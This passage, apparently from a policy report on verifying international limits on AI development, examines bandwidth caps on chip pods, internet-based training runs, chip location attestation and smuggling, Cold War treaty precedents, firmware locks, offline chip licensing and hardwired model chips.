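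The aim is to make large training runs about 100 times slower than on the same chips with fast links. A 54-day run would then take almost 15 years. At that rate, 128 pods working together would do little more work than one pod alone.

The equipment would be almost as easy to remove as to install. Scher and Thiergart see this partly as an advantage, because governments could relax the limit if large training runs became safe. But a government that left the agreement could restore the fast links by changing its networking equipment. It would already have the chips, buildings and electricity, so its breakout time could be much shorter than the four months that the fastest data-centre construction takes.

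### How much a slow link delays training

Scher and Thiergart based their limit on Llama 3.1 405B. Each weight's gradient takes two bytes, so a pod has to send about 812 GB at every step and receive as much back. A step took 6.2 seconds, so the pod needs 131 GB/s of bandwidth in each direction.

Sending text takes far less bandwidth than sending gradients. A pod of 128 H100s can read about 40,000 tokens per second with this model. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s), while gradients need about 1.5 million times as much. Writing is slower than reading and needs only about 17 KB/s.

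For a larger model with one trillion weights, gradients at two bytes each total 2 terabytes (TB). A pod has to send them and receive the averages, so 4 TB crosses its boundary at every step. The table shows how long this takes over three kinds of link, with and without better methods that cut the average traffic per step.

| Cut in communication | Data per step | 50 GB/s | 1 GB/s | 1 Mb/s each way |
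|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 TB | 80 seconds | 4,000 seconds | 185 days |
| 100-fold | 40 GB | 0.8 seconds | 40 seconds | 44 hours |
| 10,000-fold | 0.4 GB | 0.008 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 27 minutes |

If we scale up from Llama, the pod would need about 15 seconds to do the arithmetic for each step. At 1 GB/s and with ordinary methods, the exchange would make training more than 250 times slower. Cutting communication 100-fold reduces the delay to 40 seconds, so training takes roughly three times as long as it would with fast links. After a second 100-fold cut, the delay is too short to matter. At 1 Mb/s, even a 10,000-fold cut leaves 27 minutes of communication for 15 seconds of arithmetic, so training still slows by the intended factor of 100.

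A rule would also have to specify whether the limit applies to each chip or to the whole pod. The 50 GB/s in the table is the speed of a single 400 Gb/s link, but in large clusters each H100 typically has its own link, and 128 of these together could move the 4 TB in less than a second. Similarly, a limit of 1 GB/s per chip would allow a pod of 128 chips 128 GB/s in total. Llama's training needed almost exactly that much without any special methods, so such a limit would hardly restrict anything.

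Scher and Thiergart included the 10,000-fold cut to allow for better methods that make exchanges 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller. They acknowledge that multiplying the two gives a rough estimate, since the evidence for each came from different experiments. With that cut, Llama's training would need 13.1 megabytes per second. Their limit of 1 megabit per second, or 125 kilobytes per second (KB/s), is about a hundredth of that but still more than the 85 KB/s that text requires.

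They also checked pipeline parallelism, which is harder to block because activations are much smaller than gradients. Suppose an operator claimed to be running 128 separate pods but was using them as one pipeline. If the pods passed each token along as 5,000 numbers, a 1 Mb/s link would carry 12.5 tokens a second. Even with activations 100 times smaller, it would carry only 1,250 tokens a second, compared with about 2.6 million in Llama's training.

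The slow link also creates a problem for legitimate users, because loading Llama into a pod at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let operators switch to high speed occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. This window could be misused to exchange gradients between pods, but in the example above, each pod would have to train alone for about 11,000 steps between windows, far more than the 500 steps researchers had tested. A window that only let data in would be safer.

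### Training over the internet

The best-known method of training with little communication is DiLoCo, from researchers at Google DeepMind. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then shares only the total change in the weights. The groups average these changes to update the model, and all continue training from the updated version.

In the early tests that Scher and Thiergart reviewed, a model with 150 million weights did about as well with one exchange every 500 steps as with normal training. At 1.1 billion weights, results were slightly worse with an exchange every 125 steps, and worse still with one every 500. Another method, CocktailSGD, made the gradients 117 times smaller without harming results, though only in fine-tuning. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites a 2025 DeepMind study in which training with about a hundredth of the usual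 bandwidth gave comparable performance.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report a training run that they say is the largest so far across separate sites. Their model has 72 billion weights and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s (Blackwell chips) could take part. Participants trained for 30 steps at a time, then sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounded to two bits each, and saved the rest to add to the next round.

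This made each exchange 146 times smaller than it would have been with 32-bit numbers, or about 73 times smaller than with the 16-bit numbers in the example above. With one exchange every 30 steps, the total cut is about 2,200-fold, well short of the 10,000-fold that Scher and Thiergart allowed for. A participant had to upload about 2 GB per round, which takes half a minute at 500 Mb/s but more than four hours at 1 Mb/s.

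The resulting model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained on almost twice as many tokens in an ordinary data centre. It scored higher than Llama on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (67.1 per cent to 65.6), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion (80.6 per cent to 84.3). Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is imperfect because the models' training data and methods differed. Llama 2 was also more than two and a half years old by then.

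Avraham and colleagues used pipeline parallelism instead. They trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, for 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of which had consumer GPUs and internet connections of a few hundred megabits per second. They divided the model into seven stages and reduced the data passed between stages by a factor of about 100. Machines running the same stage averaged a small part of their weights in the background, so no machine had to wait for the exchange.

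Machines joined the training run 669 times and left it 607 times. The run still processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of computing power as the same training on H100s in one place, so a developer would need about 1.6 times as much hardware to train at the same speed. The final model's prediction error was close to that of a conventionally trained model.

The next table compares these runs with two earlier internet-based runs and with DeepSeek-V3. The computation figures come from the rule of thumb used earlier for DeepSeek-V3.

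| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (one cluster) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

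More computation did not always produce a better model. When Lidin and colleagues tested Consilience, it scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing at random among four answers. INTELLECT-1, a model a quarter of the size, scored 32.7 per cent.

Training Covenant-72B took about a seventh as much computation as training DeepSeek-V3, and about an eightieth of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The leading models of 2026 probably used considerably more. Training over the internet is therefore still far from the frontier, probably more because of a shortage of participants than because of slow connections. Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen their training schedule because fewer participants joined than planned, but a government that already owned thousands of pods would not have to recruit anyone.

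Larger models may also suit slow connections better. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites research showing that pipeline training needs less communication relative to computation as a model grows. The amount of arithmetic in a layer grows with roughly the square of its width, while the activations it passes on grow only in proportion to the width. Chips in a larger model's pipeline therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

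These results weaken the case for the 1 GB/s limit, because Covenant and Pluralis used connections many times slower than that. Their connections were still hundreds of times faster than 1 Mb/s, so the results do not show that the 1 Mb/s limit would fail. A pod limit could probably still work against current methods, but only if it were much lower than ordinary internet speeds and inspectors could ensure that pods had no other connections.

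### Lower limits, smaller pods and less memory

If training methods improve further, regulators could lower the bandwidth limit. Scher and Thiergart point out that text compresses well, probably to less than one bit per token. A pod reading 40,000 tokens a second would then need no more than 5 KB/s, a twenty-fifth of the proposed limit. A lower limit would hamper people who generate images, audio or video, which take up much more space than text. Operators could confine that work to certain pods under closer supervision, but those pods would need faster links, which would make them more useful for forbidden training.

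Pods could also be limited to fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that some of the best models could run on about ten chips, although larger pods were more efficient. A pod small enough to prevent any serious training would therefore make AI services slower or more expensive.

Regulators may have to accept that drawback, because a pod of a given size becomes more powerful as chips improve. A pod of 128 Blackwell chips, each capable of 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second and running at 35 per cent of that peak, could do all of DeepSeek-V3's training computation in about 11 months without exchanging gradients with any other pod. A limit on the number of chips per pod would become weaker with each new generation, so limiting the pod's total speed would be better.

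A limit on each pod's memory could also help. Training a model with a trillion weights by the common method described earlier takes 16 TB of memory, while running it takes at most 2 TB. A pod of 128 H100s has about 10 TB, enough to run the model but not to train it that way. Regulators could not set the limit much closer to 2 TB, because serving many users or handling long documents takes extra memory.

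Developers can also get around a memory limit by splitting the model between pods. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a model with 2 billion weights that was trained over the internet on 16 separate GPUs, each with 48 gigabytes of memory. Like DeepSeek-V3, the model consisted partly of specialised experts. Each GPU trained only some of them, which reduced the memory it needed and the data it had to send. Participants training Pluralis-8B likewise never had to hold more than one of the model's seven stages. Both models were small, but they show that a memory limit works only as long as the links between pods stay slow.

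Scientific simulations, such as those of the weather or of molecules, also divide their work among many processors, which have to exchange results at every step. Some of this work runs on the same chips as AI, and a 1 Mb/s limit would make it impractical across more than one pod. Ansari, writing in April 2026, found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth thresholds would stop frontier training but still allow legitimate high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart present their limit as an illustration and calculate it only for text, so it does not fill this gap. Governments might have to exempt scientific centres from the limit and inspect what those centres run.

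### Reinforcement learning inside pods

Training and use are hardest to tell apart in reinforcement learning, where inference chips can generate the answers and a smaller training machine only has to update the weights. The network traffic of a pod generating these answers looks like that of any other pod running a model. The pod sends out its answers as text at about 17 KB/s, well within the 1 Mb/s limit.

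The limit would mainly slow down sending the improved model back to the pods. A full copy of a model with a trillion weights would take 185 days to arrive over the slow link. An update compressed as heavily as Covenant's would take about two and a half days, and a pod with a high-speed window could load a full copy every 48 hours. Either way, the pods would generate answers with a version of the model that was a few days old. Reinforcement learning generally works best with answers from the latest version, so training would be less efficient but still possible.

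Scher and Thiergart acknowledge a similar problem with synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another. They write that limits on links might not slow development much if generating this data made up most of the cost of training. Regulators would then have to know what the pods were generating and where the output went, which inspectors cannot learn by looking at switches and cables.

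## Limits on where chips may be and whether they may move

Pod limits only work if inspectors know where the pods are, but AI chips are easy to move. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so one lorry could carry several hundred chips. A mobility limit would require chips to stay at sites inspectors know about.

Mobility can mean three things here. People can carry a chip from one building to another. A whole computing site can move if its owner builds it into shipping containers, a ship or a satellite. And someone in another country can use a chip's computing power over a network without moving the chip. Location rules can keep chips and sites in place, but they don't control who uses the chips remotely.

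### Why treaties limited mobile weapons

The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying missile defences that were mobile on land or based at sea, in the air or in space. The permitted launchers had to stay inside a circle with a radius of 150 kilometres, around the capital or a field of missile silos. Each side could count the other's launchers in satellite photographs of the circle. Mobile launchers would have made this count unreliable, because the same one might appear in two photographs or in none. They would also have made it easier to extend the defence of one area to the whole country, which the negotiators wanted to rule out.

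Mobile long-range missiles were a harder case, because a missile that the enemy can't find is likely to survive a surprise attack. The United States proposed banning them in 1985, but the START treaty of 1991 allowed them under special rules. Each side could have at most 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles. Road-mobile launchers had home bases of at most five square kilometres, with up to ten launchers in each, and could leave only for routine movements, relocations and dispersals. On request, a country had to open the roofs of its shelters and show the launchers to the other side's satellites. American inspectors watched the gates of the Soviet factory that assembled the missiles, and each missile had its own identifying number.

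New START had simpler rules, but Ford thought they left two gaps (*Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, 2010). On his reading, the treaty limited missiles only when they were in launchers, so a country could store unlimited spares. Earlier negotiators had assumed that a crew could reload a mobile launcher in less than four hours. The treaty also defined mobile launchers as self-propelled, which might exclude rail launchers. Ford invited readers to prove him wrong, and the US Senate later recorded its understanding that the treaty would cover rail launchers.

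A rule about chips could easily have the same two gaps. If it covered only working data centres, it would miss chips in storage, such as the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong in late 2026. If it defined a data centre as a building, it would miss one on a barge.

### Confining chips to declared sites

The equivalent rule for AI would require owners to declare every site, register every chip and report any move in advance. It would need an exception for repairs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to enforce the rule. Inspectors could count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start doing this immediately if they allowed the visits. Alternatively, the chips could prove their location remotely.

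Either way, Scher and Thiergart would track the chips themselves rather than rely on finding secret data centres. A hidden site may be hard to detect, and several modest sites can now train a model together. Chips are easier to follow because few factories make them. Tracking would have to begin at the factory, as it did with Soviet mobile missiles. Chips already in use would have to be registered through declarations and inspections.

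### How a chip can prove its location

Satellite navigation isn't good enough for this purpose, because data centres are indoors and an owner can fake the signals. The usual proposal is to time the chip's replies. Each chip would hold a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. The register would hold the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one. The check would go as follows:

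1. A server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the register.
4. The server converts the time taken into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Servers in other places repeat the test, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of the resulting circles.

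The random number prevents the owner from preparing a reply in advance. The distance follows from the speed of light, which no signal can exceed:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that replies to a server within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of it. Light in glass fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the distance to about 100 kilometres, but inspectors who can't rule out a radio link would have to use the larger figure.

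Network equipment and signing also add delay. If a chip needs five milliseconds to sign, the circle's radius grows by 750 kilometres, unless inspectors can safely subtract the delay. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. An owner can add to them by holding back a reply, but can't make a distant chip seem near.

This is often precise enough for export controls. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to answer a server there in under a millisecond to rule out its being in China. The method would be too coarse for a treaty that confined chips to particular buildings, and inspectors would still have to visit.

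The main weakness is the chip's private key. If someone extracts it, a cheap computer near the server can sign the replies while the chip works in another country, and the register will still show the chip at its approved site. Scher and Thiergart expect chips will need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method. That protection would have to withstand a state laboratory with the chip in its possession, which is much harder than withstanding a smuggler.

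The method also can't locate a chip that doesn't reply. An owner can disconnect the chip, and inspectors then know it is missing but not where it went. A government would have to treat an unexplained failure to reply as a violation, or require chips that stop working if they go too long without a successful check.

### How many chips are smuggled

Large numbers of chips have moved without such checks. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how hard it can be for outsiders to count chips after they leave the seller.

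Court cases give smaller but firmer figures. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of H100s, H200s and related equipment, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would be about 5,000 chips. The smugglers put a made-up brand name on the chips and declared them as ordinary computer parts. Prosecutors also allege that one defendant helped stage sham inspections to mislead American officials. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three more people over chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

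The largest disputed case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says that the research group C4ADS linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. American and Singaporean authorities suspected the company of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company counted every one of its chips there. The American Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 but didn't ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

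Governments can also be slow to act on what they know. On 5 November 2026, President Trump authorised, for the third time that year, a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump's crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026) relays a report, sourced to unnamed officials, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had repeatedly held it up. Trump later suggested Lutnick may have wanted to avoid upsetting relations with China. A treaty would face the same problem, because better location data gives little protection if a government prefers not to confront the violator.

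### Laws and software for tracking chips

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for exported advanced AI chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose consent the act needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

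The act would not necessarily require location attestation. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips. The Commerce Department would have a year after the act became law to impose a requirement. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) explains that the version a House committee approved 42 to 0 in March let the department accept companies' existing security practices and waive some of the rules.

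*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that this version mentions "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can move chips or bring some back before the inspectors come. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the alleged sham inspections in the 2025 case suggest the worry is realistic.

Chip makers' public and private statements about whether tracking is possible reportedly conflict. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not put this in writing or comment on his account.

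Nvidia already had software that could estimate each chip's location, partly from network delays. It announced the software in December 2025 as an optional tool for managing large numbers of GPUs, and later named it Fleet Intelligence. A program that the owner installs on each server sends information about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. The software can't switch a chip off, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it a weak defence against smuggling because owners could decline to install it.

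On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then and that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for refusing. Those GPUs are a small share of what Nvidia sells in a year.

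The software also can't cryptographically check many of the chips that smugglers have wanted most. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it can confirm the identity and configuration of Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips this way, but not of chips from the H100's generation, which includes the H200. Nvidia had not explained how it would verify locations during government audits. Fleet Intelligence may help an honest company show where its chips are, but it isn't yet strong evidence against a company that wants to hide them.

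### Ships, satellites and small devices

Movable data centres already exist. A barge moored in Stockton, California, has housed one since 2021, with about 7 megawatts of power. That would supply about 5,600 H100s, not counting cooling, based on Sastry and colleagues' estimate of power use. Moving a site of this size is slow because it needs a new power supply wherever it goes, although floating power stations of several hundred megawatts exist. A treaty could require movable data centres to stay at a declared mooring, or ban them.

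Data centres in orbit are at a much earlier stage. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 and used it to run a small language model. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres, but the application is weak evidence of what the company will build. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than a hundred times the power supplied by the International Space Station's solar panels.

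Chips in orbit could be easier to count than chips on a ship, because inspectors could count them before launch, radar can track the satellites, and adding or removing chips in orbit would be very difficult. Stopping their use would be harder, because nobody could send inspectors or cut the power. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every hour and a half, so it never stays over one country. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 keeps a satellite under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it, and that state could refuse to switch it off.

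A mobility limit would have to exempt phones and robots below some threshold, because there are too many of them to regulate this way. Apple's phones run a language model with about 3 billion weights. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots released in 2025, has 128 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each. The exemption wouldn't matter much for training the largest models, but any model that fits on an exempt device could run anywhere. People can also send trained models as files, without moving any chips.

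### Using a fixed chip from another country

A large chip that stays at its declared site can still serve users elsewhere. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives the example of a company that legally installs an American chip in a foreign data centre, which a customer in a restricted country then rents remotely. The chip would pass a location check, and the distance would hardly slow the customer down.

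Renting of this kind grew after the United States restricted sales to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but renting them out seemed lawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security now says that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals.

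The bureau's November 2026 rule, which has a threshold of 12 million TPP, addresses this gap. Data centres already providing more than that to Chinese-headquartered companies had 90 days to get a licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the threshold applies to the combined computing power of "linked" data centres that share resources or workloads. The rule also covers access through intermediaries, and it can apply to chips already installed if their use changes. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a data centre can't avoid the rule by training a model itself and supplying it to a restricted company.

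The threshold still allows a customer about 750 H100s, which could do DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in roughly five months at 35 per cent of their peak performance. A company could also rent from several data centres and claim that they were unconnected. To disprove this, officials would need to examine what the machines were doing, since training can now work over ordinary internet connections. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may have to find out about their customers' customers, which existing contracts may not allow. Nvidia's location software can't provide that information.

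The new rule limits how chips are used, whereas a mobility limit controls how many are available in each place. That number caps how much training anyone can do there. If a country has 100,000 H100s and no other AI chips, they can perform about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 35 per cent of their peak, regardless of who rents them. But calculating the cap requires an accurate count. If another 140,000 H100s were missing from the register, as many chips as CNAS's central estimate for one year of smuggling into China, the true figure would be 2.4 times as high.

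## Limits on upgrading hardware and models after installation

A register of chips describes each chip as it was when registered. Owners change their hardware afterwards, and most of the changes are ordinary upkeep. A limit on upgrades would have to allow upkeep but stop changes that turn permitted hardware into a forbidden kind.

People use "upgrade" for four different changes. An owner can replace a chip with a newer one, which involves a delivery and a technician, so inspectors might notice. An owner can add memory or faster links to existing chips, which also leaves physical traces. A new version of the firmware, the low-level program that controls a chip, leaves no physical traces and can switch on abilities the chip already had. An owner can also load a new model, which on a general-purpose AI chip only means copying a file and doesn't change the hardware.

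### Treaty rules on upgrades

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty dealt with upgrades because negotiators worried that improved anti-aircraft missiles might be able to shoot down ballistic missiles. Article VI of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (Federation of American Scientists) therefore prohibited giving non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or testing them "in an ABM mode". Article V prohibited altering the permitted launchers so that each could fire several interceptors at once. Article VII still allowed "modernization and replacement" within the treaty's other limits.

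Satellites and radars can record a test, but a capability can stay hidden inside the equipment. In the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, President Reagan concluded in 1987 that the Soviet Union had probably broken the rule on testing, because it had often operated air-defence and missile-defence equipment at the same time. He found the evidence on whether it had upgraded the anti-aircraft missiles themselves "insufficient to assess compliance". A treaty that barred owners from making inference chips able to train models would probably face the same difficulty.

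SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, used measurements instead. According to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, each side could test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile and no others. A missile was a new type if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of propellant from those tested by 1 May 1979. It was also new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent. Throw-weight is the weight of the warheads, the device that releases them and any decoys. The definition left out accuracy, so engineers could improve a missile's guidance freely.

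Designers could adjust the one new missile during its early flight tests. After the 25th launch, or after the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, its measurements had to stay within 5 per cent of their final values. A similar rule for AI chips could let a manufacturer correct early versions of a design before freezing it.

SALT II also limited future missiles by restricting their silos. Each side could modernise a silo but not increase its internal volume by more than 32 per cent. For a data centre, the nearest equivalent is a cap on its power supply. Such a cap would restrain upgrades less than it appears to, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. By the estimates given earlier, 25 megawatts can run either 20,000 H100s or about 170 racks of Blackwell chips, and the racks are about 1.6 times as fast in total.

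### How maintenance became a dispute

The United States could not measure Soviet missiles as precisely as the 5 per cent rule required. In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a missile that the Americans called the SS-24, which the Soviets declared as their one new type. Early the next year they began testing another, the SS-25, and described it as a modernisation of the SS-13, a 1960s missile.

The American government said the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 per cent greater than the SS-13's, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had set the old missile's figure too low and the new one's too high. Moscow would not publish the specifications and encoded much of the data its missiles transmitted during tests. By June 1986 it had deployed 72 SS-25s. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement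 in SALT Verification* reports that American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet missiles were uncertain by about 10 per cent, twice the treaty's tolerance.

Some Americans doubted that the violation mattered much. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) argued that most of the alleged breaches lay at the fringes of the rules, although it agreed that the Soviet Union was trying to exploit loopholes with the SS-25. The United States never ratified SALT II but observed it until 1986, when Reagan ended the policy and gave Soviet violations as his main reason.

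The United States made a similar argument when it replaced its own early-warning radars at Thule, Greenland, which had been in service since 1960. The ABM Treaty exempted the old radars because they existed when the two countries signed it. American officials called the replacement a modification, but a critic quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Updating radars violates treaty. Analyst says US is `nibbling' at ABM treaty* called the planned radars entirely new.

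The new radar at Thule began work in June 1987. It had a range of 3,200 miles instead of 3,000, covered an arc of 240 degrees instead of 200, and needed half the staff. The base commander told the Los Angeles Times, in *Radar Warning System at Edge of World Angers Soviets, Eskimos*, that it had the same mission as the old one. The Soviet Foreign Ministry protested that it was a qualitatively new system. Both descriptions were reasonable, since nobody would replace a worn-out radar by copying a design almost 30 years old.

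Laboratory tests of chips would largely avoid the measurement problem. The replacement problem is harder to avoid because chip makers usually stop producing a model after a few years, and owners who need spare parts will then ask for newer chips.

### Signed firmware and disabled circuits

Many chips already block unauthorised firmware. The manufacturer signs each version with a private key, and the chip uses the matching public key to check the signature at startup. It runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. A treaty could use this check to keep a bandwidth limit in place. The same method could restrict a chip to models that an inspectorate had signed, but the inspectorate would then have to approve every routine change to a model.

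Manufacturers also disable parts of a chip before selling it, either because those parts are faulty or because they want to sell a cheaper version. Whether buyers can reverse this depends on the method. In 2009 AMD, an American chip maker, sold three-core processors made from four-core silicon, and many buyers switched on the fourth core. Manufacturers can instead cut the connection permanently with tiny fuses inside the chip. Nobody is publicly known to have restored the idle circuits of an H20, though a state laboratory that succeeded would have little reason to announce it.

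The best-known test of a firmware lock on graphics chips began in February 2021 with Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card. Nvidia wanted the card to go to people who played video games rather than people who used it to earn, or "mine", the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so it added a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed. Nvidia said nobody could remove the limiter because the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software through which a computer controls the card) all checked each other.

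The next month, Nvidia released a test version of the driver that disabled the limiter on some machines. It withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. In May 2021 it extended the limiter to newly made versions of several faster cards. By August, independent programmers had recovered about 70 per cent of the full mining speed on these cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that recovered all of it. Ethereum abolished mining four months later.

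The limiter therefore lasted a little over a year in weakened form, during a period when mining was very profitable. The delay had some value, although graphics cards remained scarce and expensive for most of that time. The limiter is weak evidence about permanently disabled circuits, because any program it did not recognise as mining could always run at full speed. It is better evidence about throttling a chip for certain kinds of work, which also requires recognising the work. Private programmers defeated the limiter with only the chips they had bought, and a government would have far greater resources.

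Owners have also changed the hardware itself. By 2023, workshops in China were selling Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a card from 2018, with 22 gigabytes of memory instead of the original 11. By early 2025, some were selling the newer RTX 4090 with 48 gigabytes instead of 24. These cards generally worked with Nvidia's ordinary drivers. The extra memory allows one card to run a larger model, though it does not make the arithmetic faster. A model with 70 billion weights needs 35 gigabytes at four bits per weight, so it fits on the altered RTX 4090 but not on the original.

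The main American measures would also not capture the change. Total processing performance (TPP) does not depend on memory, and the January 2026 rule limits memory bandwidth, not capacity. A technology-based limit that used memory to separate inference from training would have to cover memory added later. Adding memory to data-centre chips is harder because their memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor, and adding more would require specialised factory equipment.

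### Licences that run out

With offline licensing, a chip stops working unless its owner regularly obtains permission to continue. Ansari describes a design by a researcher named Petrie that builds this into the circuits. In outline, it works like this:

1. The chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a licence that contains the number and a usage allowance.
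3. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory.
4. If the signature is valid, the chip adds the allowance to its balance.
5. The balance falls as the chip works, and essential circuits stop when it reaches zero.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The method is called offline because the chip doesn't need an internet connection; the owner can carry the messages by other means.

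Petrie would put thousands of these locks on every chip, so that an attacker could not unlock the chip by breaking just one. Each lock needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand locks would need up to 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. But because the locks are spread out, no single protective casing surrounds them, and an attacker with physical access can reach every one.

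If a country leaves an agreement, its licensed chips work only until their allowance runs out, instead of for years as permanently unlocked chips would. Longer licences therefore let the country do more computation after it leaves. With full 90-day licences, 100,000 H100s running at 35 per cent of their peak speed can perform about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 80 times the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3. With seven-day licences, they can perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still more than six times the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3. Very short licences reduce this further, but a fault at the licensing authority could then shut down legitimate services within days or hours.

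No AI chip has such locks yet. Ansari says this kind of mechanism needs further research, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop it. It would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Chips made earlier would keep running without a licence until governments collected them or they wore out.

### Chips with the model built in

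Taalas, a Canadian start-up that builds a model into its silicon, has gone furthest towards hardware that nobody can upgrade. Its HC1 chip contains Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in July 2024. Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, which AI Central's *Hardwired* puts at 74 times the speed of an Nvidia H200. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports that the company's online demonstration displayed 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second for typical questions. Willison (2026) notes in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that Taalas rounded the model's weights to three or six bits each to fit it on the chip.

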